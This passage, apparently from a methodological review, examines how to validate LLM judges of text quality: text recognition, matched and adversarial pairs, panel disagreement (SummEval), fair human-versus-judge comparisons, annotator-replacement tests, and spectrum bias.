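In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) checked whether a judge's written reasoning showed that it recognised the texts it was scoring. He gave DeepSeek R1 thirty texts on six levels, from Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, the model identified four of the five literary texts and two of the five pieces of literary journalism, but none of the twenty texts on the lower levels. On a George Orwell essay, for example, it wrote, "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately". The four literary texts it recognised averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the fifth, by James Baldwin, got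 8.

Moëll then wrote five imitations of the literary authors on new subjects. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. As he points out, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fame, because an imitation of Morrison is probably worse than Morrison. A fairer test would use excellent texts by little-known writers, or good ones published after the judge's training ended.

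In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had a model score 100 short stories in two ways, once from the text without the title or author and once from only the title and author. The scores were nearly the same, which Wang and Zhou consider a sign of robustness. But half the stories were classics by writers such as Kafka and Chekhov, which a model could recognise from the text alone. If it did, both sets of scores may have measured reputation. Instructions not to use prior knowledge don't rule this out, just as instructions to ignore language and order didn't prevent bias in GPT-3.5.

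Recognition is a particular risk for the writing-style set because its strong side includes Shakespeare, famous speeches and fiction. If GPT-3.5 had simply preferred these 18 texts and guessed on the rest, it would have reached about 73%. Fame alone therefore can't account for its 97.6%, but it could have made many of the pairs easier to judge than an ordinary comparison of styles.

### Matching texts within a source

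The most direct way to keep a judge from using source as a proxy for quality is to take both texts in each pair from the same source. Curators can pair a well-written restaurant review with a poor one, or a featured Wikipedia article with a neglected one, and match their lengths and subjects. A judge that only recognises reviews would then score at chance on the review pairs. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) drew on an unusually well-matched source, Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which tells the same trivial story in 99 styles.

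*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and the research group M-A-P, shows how much work matching takes. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to many creative writing tasks. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical or factual errors or didn't follow the task. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, graded the rest from 0 to 3. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too different, which left 1,800 pairs.

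On these pairs, 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The best reached 68.7% on the English pairs. The drop from the high nineties can't all be attributed to the missing shortcuts, because the responses were also much closer in quality than a novel and a spam message. The test used models from 2025, and one small model trained specifically to compare responses reached 81.8% in English, so the pairs were not too hard to judge. The matching was imperfect, because the preferred responses varied in length much more than the rejected ones.

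Matching strong and weak texts by source takes labour and leaves fewer pairs to compare. If forty strong and forty weak texts come from ten sources, each supplying four of each kind, only 160 of the 1,600 possible pairs are within a source. *MeditronFO* (2026) had a similar problem when trying to rule out length bias in medical answers. In four of its comparisons, only 6 to 50 of 516 questions had answers of similar length, too few for a check with much statistical power.

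### Damaging one quality at a time

Researchers can take one good text and damage it instead of searching for two matched texts. The original and the edited version have the same author, subject and source, so a preference for the original must come from the edit. Moëll did this with passages from five famous books. The table shows how much each type of edit lowered the score out of 10, averaged over five runs.

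| Edit | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Replace unusual words with common ones | 0.41 |
| Remove imagery and sensory detail | 0.56 |
| Break varied sentences into short, uniform ones | 1.99 |
| Rewrite in a neutral, generic voice | 2.34 |
| Fragment and simplify the sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

The judge's scores changed with sentence structure but hardly changed when the vocabulary was simplified, although its reasoning often included praise for precise word choice. This kind of result is more informative than an agreement rate because it shows which features of a text affect the score, and it can also show that the judge's explanation of its scores is incomplete.

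However, a model could give a passage a high score because it recognises the source. The vocabulary edit changed the opening of Morrison's *Beloved* from "124 was spiteful" to "124 was mean", which a model that knows the book could still recognise. The combined edit changed it to "The house was bad", which reads worse but also hides the source, so a lower score could reflect either change. Using obscure originals would avoid this problem.

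Simpler edits can serve as an entry test. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) requires a judge to prefer an intact story over a shuffled one in at least 80% of pairs. Shuffling changes the order but not the words or length, so a judge can't pass by relying on vocabulary or length. The 80% threshold is lenient for such obvious damage, and passing shows only that the judge detects disorder.

Researchers can also do the opposite and change a suspected shortcut while keeping the criterion as constant as possible. For example, they can add a few misspellings to an elegant essay, pad an explanation with filler or remove the author's name. If the judge's choice changes, the shortcut has some influence.

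Editing requires skill and time, and an edit rarely affects just one quality. Shorter sentences change the rhythm as well as the structure, and new misspellings may reasonably count against polish. Edited texts can also look unnatural, so a judge may detect the tampering even if it can't compare two ordinary texts. In Moëll's experiment, one person made all the edits and no human readers scored them, so we don't know whether people would have found the vocabulary changes equally minor.

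### Pairs designed to mislead

In an adversarial pair, a shortcut favors the answer that fails the criterion, so a judge using the shortcut chooses wrongly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 of the pairs, the wrong answer tends to be more polished or engaging. In the other 100, which they adapted from existing collections, the wrong answer has no special appeal.

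Many of these adversarial pairs began with two instructions that were similar but not equivalent. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. The second answer therefore looked better, even though it answered the wrong instruction. Other misleading answers came from GPT-4 or were written by hand.

Next, they tested each candidate pair on four versions of a ChatGPT judge, showing the answers in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. They discarded a pair if most of its verdicts were right. Finally, they checked the remaining pairs by hand to make sure one answer was objectively better.

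With a basic prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Two human experts agreed with each other on 18 of 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, so the adversarial pairs were no harder for people. Adding explicit rules to the prompt, such as prioritizing whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction, raised GPT-4's adversarial score to 80.8%. Three smaller models trained on preferences scored between 31% and 38%, well below chance, which suggests that superficial appeal led them to choose the wrong answer.

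ChatGPT judges, using the same version of GPT-3.5 that Wettig and colleagues used as their judge, also scored around chance. This shows that polish could mislead the model when it conflicted with the criterion, which the writing-style set didn't test. The result is compatible with the model's 97.6% on writing style, because following instructions is a different criterion and Zeng and colleagues had kept only pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong.

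Newer sets use the same principle. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs a bare correct answer with a long, persuasive but incorrect chain of reasoning. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer, even when the image contradicts it. In one existing test set, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and judges scored above 65%. When the researchers removed pairs until it was the wrong choice in half, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. A rule that always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original set and 50% on the reduced one, so the judges did little better than the rule.

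For documents, curators could pair a careful home-made explanation of fractions with a glossy university brochure. This works only if someone thinks of the shortcut beforehand and writes or finds pairs that exploit it. Adversarial sets are also deliberately unrepresentative, so GPT-4's 73% on LLMBar isn't an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary answers. If researchers select pairs by testing them on one judge, as Zeng and colleagues did, the scores are biased against that judge and perhaps against closely related models.

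### Baselines, breakdowns and omitted sources

Researchers can also easily report how often simple rules agree with the existing reference set, alongside the judge's agreement rate. A rule might choose the longer text, the one with fewer misspellings, or the one that a word-based classifier scores as more like an edited publication. The judge's 97% is impressive if the best rule reaches 60%. But if that rule reaches 96%, the set provides almost no evidence that the judge assesses style, although the judge may still do so.

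Length and spelling rules take minutes to program and need no further queries to the judge. A classifier needs training texts from outside the reference set, or it could memorise the answers. The main limitation is that a weak baseline rules out only the shortcuts somebody thought to program.

Breaking the agreement rate down by source pair takes even less work, since the judge's choices already exist. The rate on pairs of high-level and niche Wikipedia articles would show whether GPT-3.5 could judge educational value when both texts came from the same site. Researchers can also split the pairs by whether a shortcut helps. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines length bias as accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. A judge that scores 99% when the better answer is longer and 70% when it is shorter has a bias of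 29 points. If most of the better answers were long, its overall rate would still be high and the bias would be easy to miss.

The figures for these smaller groups are less certain. The Wikipedia cell for educational value has 50 pairs from only 15 articles, and the cell comparing court rulings with Enron spam has nine pairs from six documents. A low figure in a cell is therefore a reason to read the texts rather than a precise measurement.

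Leaving out one source at a time shows whether the overall result depends on any single source. Without the 15 Pixar summaries, the facts and trivia set would have 1,000 pairs. If all of the roughly 130 errors involved those summaries, agreement would rise to 100%, but if none did, it would fall to 87%. Researchers who tune a prompt can also tune it on all sources but one and test it on the one they left out. They can do the same with a word-based classifier to see whether it also works on an unfamiliar source.

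Recalculating the rate takes almost no work, but repeating the tuning for each of the eleven kinds of source in the writing-style set would take eleven rounds of work, each with a small test group. The method also can't expose a shortcut common to all the strong sources. For example, if the judge's scores depend on signs of editing, leaving out the novels won't reveal it, because the remaining speeches and Wikipedia articles were also edited.

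## Whose judgement the expected labels record

Even if the judge isn't relying on shortcuts, the expected labels may be wrong. In a reference set for writing style, somebody decided that the novel is better written than the restaurant review, and the agreement rate measures how often the judge agrees with that person. Few readers would dispute that label, but for other texts and criteria, the label can depend heavily on whom the researchers ask.

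### Opinions, panels and facts about a text

The simplest source of a label is the curators' own opinion. Wettig and colleagues sorted the documents into strong and weak themselves, so the 97.6% on writing style is the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 agreed with them. They also wrote the prompt, so if they had an unusual idea of educational value, such as one that favours school lessons over a good biography, it could shape both the prompt and the labels without lowering the agreement rate.

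Researchers can instead collect ratings from a panel, as Peng and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4 with the majority vote of five annotators. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual annotators' quirks, but it still reflects any view that most of the five share.

Other labels come from a fact about the text's origin, such as a Pulitzer Prize, Wikipedia's star for featured articles, or an edit that deliberately made the text worse. Anyone can check such a label without rating the text, but the curators still have to assume that the fact indicates how well the text meets the criterion. Wikipedia's editors award the star for sourcing and coverage as well as for prose, so a judge of style that correctly prefers an elegant article without a star to a dry one with it would be marked wrong. Deliberate changes can also fail to have the intended effect. Gupta and colleagues told a model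 to promote itself, but it did so about as often as the ordinary model.

Readers often can't tell what kind of people were on a panel. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an LLM to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90% of tasks, but reported annotator training for only 19% and language proficiency for only 24%. Papers that used human ratings to evaluate models gave fewer details than those that used them to build datasets. For a criterion like writing style, the annotators' command of the language could easily affect the labels.

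### One judge and two panels

SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles, shows how much the choice of panel can matter. Sixteen systems each summarized the same 100 articles, producing 1,600 summaries. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, followed the same instructions to grade every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

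In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-32B grade the same summaries, then correlated its scores with each panel's average.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert average | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowd average | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Expert average and crowd average | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
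| One crowdworker and the average of the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A researcher with only the experts' ratings would think the judge fairly good, while one with only the crowdworkers' ratings would think it useless.

Careless crowdworkers would be an obvious explanation, but their ratings were too consistent for that. If two single raters correlate at R₁, the reliability of the average of k raters is

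R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁).

For coherence, R₁ is 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.56 among the experts, which gives a reliability of 0.83 for the average of five crowdworkers and 0.79 for the average of three experts. Random error in the ratings limits a judge's correlation with each average to the square root of its reliability, about 0.91 for the crowd and 0.89 for the experts. Dividing by this limit to correct for the error raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03.

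A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the same model. From smallest to largest, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

The crowdworkers seem to have responded to something other than the quality of the summaries. The choice of article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The choice of summarization system explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than expected by chance, but 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The crowdworkers may have been reacting to the news stories, though the data don't show which features of the stories mattered.

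Each panel is reliable in the sense that its members agree with one another. But the two panels' average ratings are almost unrelated, so they can't both be valid measures of coherence, and agreement within a panel can't show which one is valid. The crowd's ratings are no use for comparing the 16 systems because they don't distinguish between them, but that doesn't prove that the experts' ratings are valid.

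The panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second, while the crowdworkers rated anonymously in a single round. The experts' agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers, so the experts agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers before seeing one another's scores. Narayanan doesn't identify what caused the split and warns against reading it as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work. The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. Narayanan examined 13 collections, but only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual texts, since most merge their annotators or have only one group.

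The split between groups would probably be much smaller when comparing a novel with a spam message than when comparing two summaries of the same article. But a reference set labelled by only one group can't show even a large split.

### Why an average is easier to match than a person

Agreement between people is a natural benchmark for an LLM judge, but the comparison is fair only if the judge and each person are scored against the same target. Researchers often compare the judge with the average of several people's judgements, but each person with only one other person. The average is easier to agree with because individual errors partly cancel out.

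The size of this advantage follows from a short calculation. Suppose a judge correlates at r with each of k raters, and the raters correlate at h with one another. If the raters' scores are equally spread out, the judge's correlation with their average is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h)).

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five LLM judges rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On task quality, defined as whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check, the judges' correlation with single raters was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two raters. Against the average of all three raters, the judges' correlation rose to 0.519. The formula gives the same value for r = 0.418, h = 0.474 and k = 3, so averaging accounts for the whole increase, and the 0.519 doesn't show that the judges are ahead of people.

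Mukherjee and colleagues then made the comparison fair by setting one rater aside and scoring both that rater and the judges against the average of the other two. Their results correspond to a correlation of about 0.55 for the rater and 0.49 for the judges.

The judges did much worse on two more subjective criteria. Their agreement with people, as a percentage of people's agreement with each other, was 58% for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucinations, compared with 88% for task quality. But the judges agreed with each other on these two criteria about as much as people did, so a researcher who used a second LLM as the reference would have seen no sign of a problem.

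Labels that people settle by discussion can have a similar effect. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-Pro matched such labels in 79.9% of cases, just above the 79.2% agreement between two people before the discussion. It matched individuals' pre-discussion labels in only 74.8% of cases. On alpha, the model still scored slightly higher than people in this second comparison (0.602 to 0.585), so the result here also depends on the statistic.

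### Matched and pairwise gaps

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes two fairer comparisons. For the matched gap, researchers measure how well each person agrees with the median of the others, then subtract the judge's agreement with the median of the whole panel. The pairwise gap is the average agreement between two people minus the average agreement between the judge and one person. A positive gap means that people did better than the judge.

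The table shows both comparisons for the best judges from three earlier studies of software texts. The raw gap comes from the usual comparison, which compares the judge with the panel's median but people with one another. All figures are differences in alpha.

| Texts and criterion | Judge | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries (three criteria, two programming languages) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
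| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Readability of code | Mistral Large | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The raw gap favours the judge in two of the nine comparisons. The matched and pairwise gaps favour people in all nine, although the difference for readability could be due to chance. Newer judges didn't reliably close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the panel's median more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons.

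Even a matched comparison can mislead when researchers look only at disputed texts. On code summaries that all three raters graded differently for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median grade was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while agreement among the raters was close to zero. The matched gap of −0.43 in both languages is not good evidence of superhuman judgement, because selecting summaries on which these same raters disagreed guaranteed that their agreement would be low.

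To measure this effect, the researchers took the summaries on which two human raters disagreed and treated the third rater as the judge. That rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than people do.

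### When more than one answer is reasonable

People can disagree without anyone making a mistake, because some questions have several defensible answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", a rater who thinks both are reasonable has to pick one, and different raters may have different habits for choosing.

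These habits can distort an agreement rate. Suppose a panel labels 100 comments, of which 60 have a clear answer and 40 could go either way, and it labels all the unclear ones "no". Judge A interprets every comment as the panel does but labels the unclear ones "yes", so it matches the panel on only 60. Judge B misinterprets 15 of the clear comments but labels the unclear ones "no", so it matches on 85. Judge B gets the higher agreement rate even though it interprets the comments less accurately.

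Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking each rater for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. Judges A and B would then be easy to tell apart, because A's response sets would match the panel's on all 100 comments. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question serves the same purpose if raters always use it when both answers seem reasonable.

An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tests five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The lowest option was "not toxic or hard to say", and nobody had asked the raters who chose it whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions about what share would have. If the share was 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest agreement with the panel's most common answer and was also the best at filtering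 comments as people would. At 30% it still had the highest agreement, but it made the same filtering decision as people on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. In the final version, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

The prompt that Wettig and colleagues used also forces a choice between the two texts. That does no harm when one is a novel and the other is spam, because only one answer is reasonable. But either answer would probably be reasonable for many pairs drawn at random from a web corpus.

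### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to take a person's place. A high agreement rate doesn't establish this. The test needs at least three annotators and, they estimate, 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the LLM or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. If they do equally well, both get credit.
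2. Work out the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the LLM.
3. Subtract a margin from the annotator's share, because human work costs more. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Then test whether the LLM's share is significantly larger than what remains.
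4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The LLM and the excluded person are compared with the same target here, so the procedure avoids the unfair comparison with an average. But the outcome depends heavily on the margin. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM does better than an expert on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The shares are 0.80 for the LLM and 0.85 for the expert. The LLM wins with a margin of 0.2 (p is about 0.007) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p is about 0.2). An LLM can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

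Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, but success varied within a single task. In ratings of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape. With a margin of 0.2, most of the best models that passed needed fewer than 100 items, while a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

The test is hard to pass when the annotators disagree a lot, because the judge then has no consistent answer to match. It also rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score, even though it would never express a minority view, however reasonable.

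The original test also requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60 (a disagreement of 0.40), alpha may fall by 0.04.

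About 100 items were often enough for this version too. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. On one image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues argue that most projects need one label per item, so the annotators' shared view is what matters. They acknowledge that an LLM can pass the test while missing the view of a smaller group, and suggest testing each group separately when that matters. They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

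Neither test can show that the panel is right. The judge that Narayanan studied might do well against SummEval's experts, but it would almost certainly fail against the crowdworkers. The tests also suit random samples better than sets of obvious cases. On obvious cases, the LLM and the excluded person would both agree with everyone else nearly every time, so the margin would let the LLM pass.

### Should a reference set contain only undisputed cases?

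Curators can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing texts whose ranking nobody would dispute. If every competent reader puts the novel above the spam message, the label is the same whether it comes from the authors, five annotators or a crowd, and averaging opinions doesn't change it.

A reference set limited to unanimous cases leaves out those on which people differ, and these can make up most of the material. When grading how well each commit message described the change, all six raters agreed on only 8.5% of the messages. All three raters agreed on 30% to 64% of the code summaries, depending on the criterion and programming language. A judge could do well on the unanimous texts and still follow one group's taste on the rest.

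Defenders of undisputed cases can reply that a first check only has to catch judges that fail on obvious pairs, and that a mismatch on a disputed pair might mean either the judge or the label is wrong. Undisputed cases can also be hard to judge. When all three raters gave a code summary the same grade for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with that grade was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. Many of those summaries may have been of middling quality, so undisputed cases needn't be extreme ones.

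The reply is convincing as long as the researchers use the result to reject bad judges or to continue testing good ones. It doesn't justify using the judge on disputed texts without a further check. For that purpose, discarding every disputed text also wastes data. Keeping only the unanimous commit messages would have left 34 of 400 and made the confidence intervals 1.3 to 2 times as wide.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* suggests weighting the texts instead. A text's weight is how much closer the human grades are to one another, on average, than random grades would be to them. If three people grade a text 5, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, the average distance between their grades is 0. Random grades, with each grade equally likely, would be 2 points away on average, so the text gets a weight of 2. Grades of 4, 4 and 3 give a weight of about 0.67, and grades of 1, 3 and 5 give zero. On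 the question of why the code changed, half of the commit messages were disputed, but they carried only 17% of the weight. Weighting keeps partly disputed texts in the test, though the most disputed ones still drop out.

Curators who want an undisputed set can check it by having an outside reader label the documents. Wettig and colleagues report no labels from anyone outside the team to support their claim that other readers would sort the documents the same way. At three minutes a document, an outside reader could sort all 80 documents for one criterion in four hours. If that reader's labels matched the curators' on every document, the rule of three suggests that the two would differ on fewer than about 4% of similar documents. If several didn't match, the curators could remove those documents or keep them as a separate, disputed group.

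## Clear-cut pairs and close pairs

Researchers who check a judge on novels and spam usually want to use it on texts of middling quality. Whether the judge also does well on those texts depends largely on the quality gap, or how far apart two texts are on the criterion's underlying scale. The gap is large in a clear-cut pair and small in a close pair.

### Expected agreement at each quality gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the better of two texts with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the quality gap between them. The middle column of the table gives this probability, which is the expected agreement rate if the label always names the better text.

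Labels may also come from one person who is as uncertain as the judge, so that each picks the better text with probability σ(Δ). If their errors are independent, the probability that they agree, either both picking the better text or both picking the worse one, is σ(Δ)² + (1 − σ(Δ))².

| Quality gap | Judge picks the better text | Judge agrees with one equally uncertain person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 96% |
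| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The same judge would score 98% on pairs with a gap of 4 and 62% on pairs with a gap of 0.5.

Agreement with professional writers also grows with the gap between scores. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a small model to score writing from 1 to 10, using AI-written passages before and after experts had edited them. Nine professional writers then ranked different versions of 100 texts. When the model's scores for two versions were at most 0.5 points apart, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When they were more than 3 points apart, this rose to 80%. These points are not Bradley-Terry units, and the model is not a prompted LLM.

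The table also helps explain how a judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of machine-written research reports, and five experts judged each pair. The judge matched an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. If each expert picks the better report with probability 0.7, two of them will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Even a judge that always picked the better report would match an individual expert only 70% of the time. The judge's 68% is close to that maximum, although with ten pairs its 95% interval is 54% to 80%.

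### From 100% on the reference set to 85% on the corpus

Suppose a judge is always right on clear-cut pairs and guesses on close ones. It scores 100% on a reference set of clear-cut pairs. If 30% of the pairs in the target corpus are close, its expected agreement rate there is

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%.

A better judge that gets 80% of the close pairs right would also score 100% on the reference set, but 94% on the corpus. The reference set can't distinguish the two judges, and adding more clear-cut pairs would only narrow the confidence interval around 100%.

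The mix of large and small gaps in a real corpus depends on how much the texts vary. If their true ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 28% of random pairs are less than 1 apart, and a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better text in about 83% of random pairs. With a standard deviation of 1, about 52% of pairs are that close, and the judge picks the better text in about 72%. The judge would therefore do worse on a corpus after a crude filter had removed the spam, because the remaining texts are more alike.

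### Ten documents ranked by style

Wettig and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on some less obvious pairs when they ranked ten texts by writing style. From best to worst, these were:

1. the opening of Fitzgerald's novel
2. the abstract of a paper on CRISPR gene editing
3. a featured Wikipedia article about a coal shortage in Alberta
4. a news article
5. a review of *The Godfather*
6. the sushi review
7. a Reddit post
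8. a story written by a child
9. several spam messages
10. a string of random characters

GPT-3.5's pairwise choices matched about 89.5% of this ranking's 45 pairs, compared with roughly 80% for its scores, so about five pairwise choices were wrong. The ranking contains nine pairs of neighbours. If all five errors were among them, GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing on those pairs. The errors could also be more spread out. If the texts are evenly spaced and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of about 0.85 in log-odds per rank would produce the observed rate, with about 70% agreement on neighbours and 99% on texts five ranks apart. Wettig and colleagues don't report which pairs GPT-3.5 got wrong, so we can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

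Some of the wrong choices may also be defensible. Readers could reasonably prefer the Wikipedia article's prose to the CRISPR abstract's.

### How often GPT-3.5 was undecided

The pairs that Wettig and colleagues sampled from the corpus have no expected labels, but the judge's repeated answers give a rough idea of how many were close. They called a verdict confident if one text won at least three quarters of the replies, a lead of at least 50 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score gap of at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

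The table shows the share of pairs with a confident verdict, calculated from their counts. The last source row presumably covers pairs of texts from two different sources.

| Source of the pair | Writing style | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 77% | 74% |
| Wikipedia | 70% | 73% |
| Books | 70% | 74% |
| StackExchange | 48% | 67% |
| arXiv papers | 48% | 60% |
| GitHub | 27% | 70% |
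| Other | 78% | 66% |
| All pairs | 72% | 71% |

GPT-3.5 was usually undecided about the writing style of two GitHub files, which are mostly code, but not about their educational value. A pair can therefore be close on one criterion and clear-cut on another. If GPT-3.5 were right on every confident pair and guessed on the rest, its agreement rate for writing style would be 86% overall but only 63% on GitHub.

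These estimates are rough because the judge's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is correct. The judge may prefer the wrong text every time, for instance because that text is longer. It may also split its replies evenly because of position bias, even when people would see a clear difference between the texts.

Wettig and colleagues discarded the undecided pairs before training the smaller model that rated the corpus. Only 2,802 of the 176,986 confident style verdicts came from GitHub pairs. The researchers also tested the smaller model only on confident verdicts. Its agreement with GPT-3.5 on style rose from 94.5% to 97.3% when they raised the required margin from 50 to 80 points, because the higher margin left out more of the close pairs.

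### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can seem more accurate than it is if researchers try it only on people who are plainly ill or plainly healthy.

Suppose a blood test measures a substance whose level averages 0 in healthy people and 4 in patients with advanced disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If doctors treat any level above 2 as a sign of disease, the test detects 97.7% of the advanced cases and clears 97.7% of the healthy people.

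But the people who come to a clinic are harder to tell apart. Suppose the level averages 2.5 in patients with early disease and 1 in patients whose symptoms have another cause. With the same threshold, the test detects only 69% of the early cases and clears only 84% of the other patients.

Validating an LLM judge on a reference set of novels and spam is like evaluating a medical test on people with advanced disease and healthy people. Doctors can avoid the bias this causes by evaluating the test on the kind of patients who will take it. For an LLM judge, this means labelling texts from the target corpus, or measuring agreement separately on easy and hard cases and weighting the results by how common each kind is.

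Glass and Miron (2026), in *COMPORCA*, used such weights. Their judge, the open model LongCat-2.0, labelled 4.2 million examples from OpenOrca, a corpus for training language models to follow instructions. For each example, it judged five times whether the response fulfilled the request. All five verdicts were "compliant" for 94.75% of the examples and "noncompliant" for 1.28%. The verdicts were split for the other 3.97%.

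Glass labelled 150 examples from each of these three groups without seeing the judge's votes. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human labels.

| Examples | Verdict used | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five votes "compliant" | Unanimous | 97.3% |
| All five votes "noncompliant" | Unanimous | 86.7% |
| One vote "noncompliant" | Majority | 44.7% |
| Two votes "noncompliant" | Majority | 39.5% |
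| All 450 | Single | 83.3% |
| All 450, weighted to match the corpus | Single | 95.8% |

The last two rows describe the same verdicts. Split cases make up a third of the sample but only 4% of the corpus, so weighting raises the agreement rate by 12.5 points. For a reference set of clear-cut pairs, which is easier than the corpus, weighting would lower the rate. But that correction requires labels for some close pairs, because without them there is no close-pair result to give more weight.

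Glass and Miron also measured agreement after dropping every example on which the five verdicts differed. Agreement rose from 83.3% to 92.0%, and the sample shrank from 450 to 300. They point out that asking repeatedly identified the unstable cases so that users could exclude them, but didn't improve the labels.

Another model won't necessarily agree with a unanimous verdict. Given the same prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with only 19.5% of the unanimous "noncompliant" labels in a sample of 2,000. Most of the disagreements concerned responses stating that the input didn't support an answer, which DeepSeek usually counted as compliant.

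### Cases that are hard for people or for models

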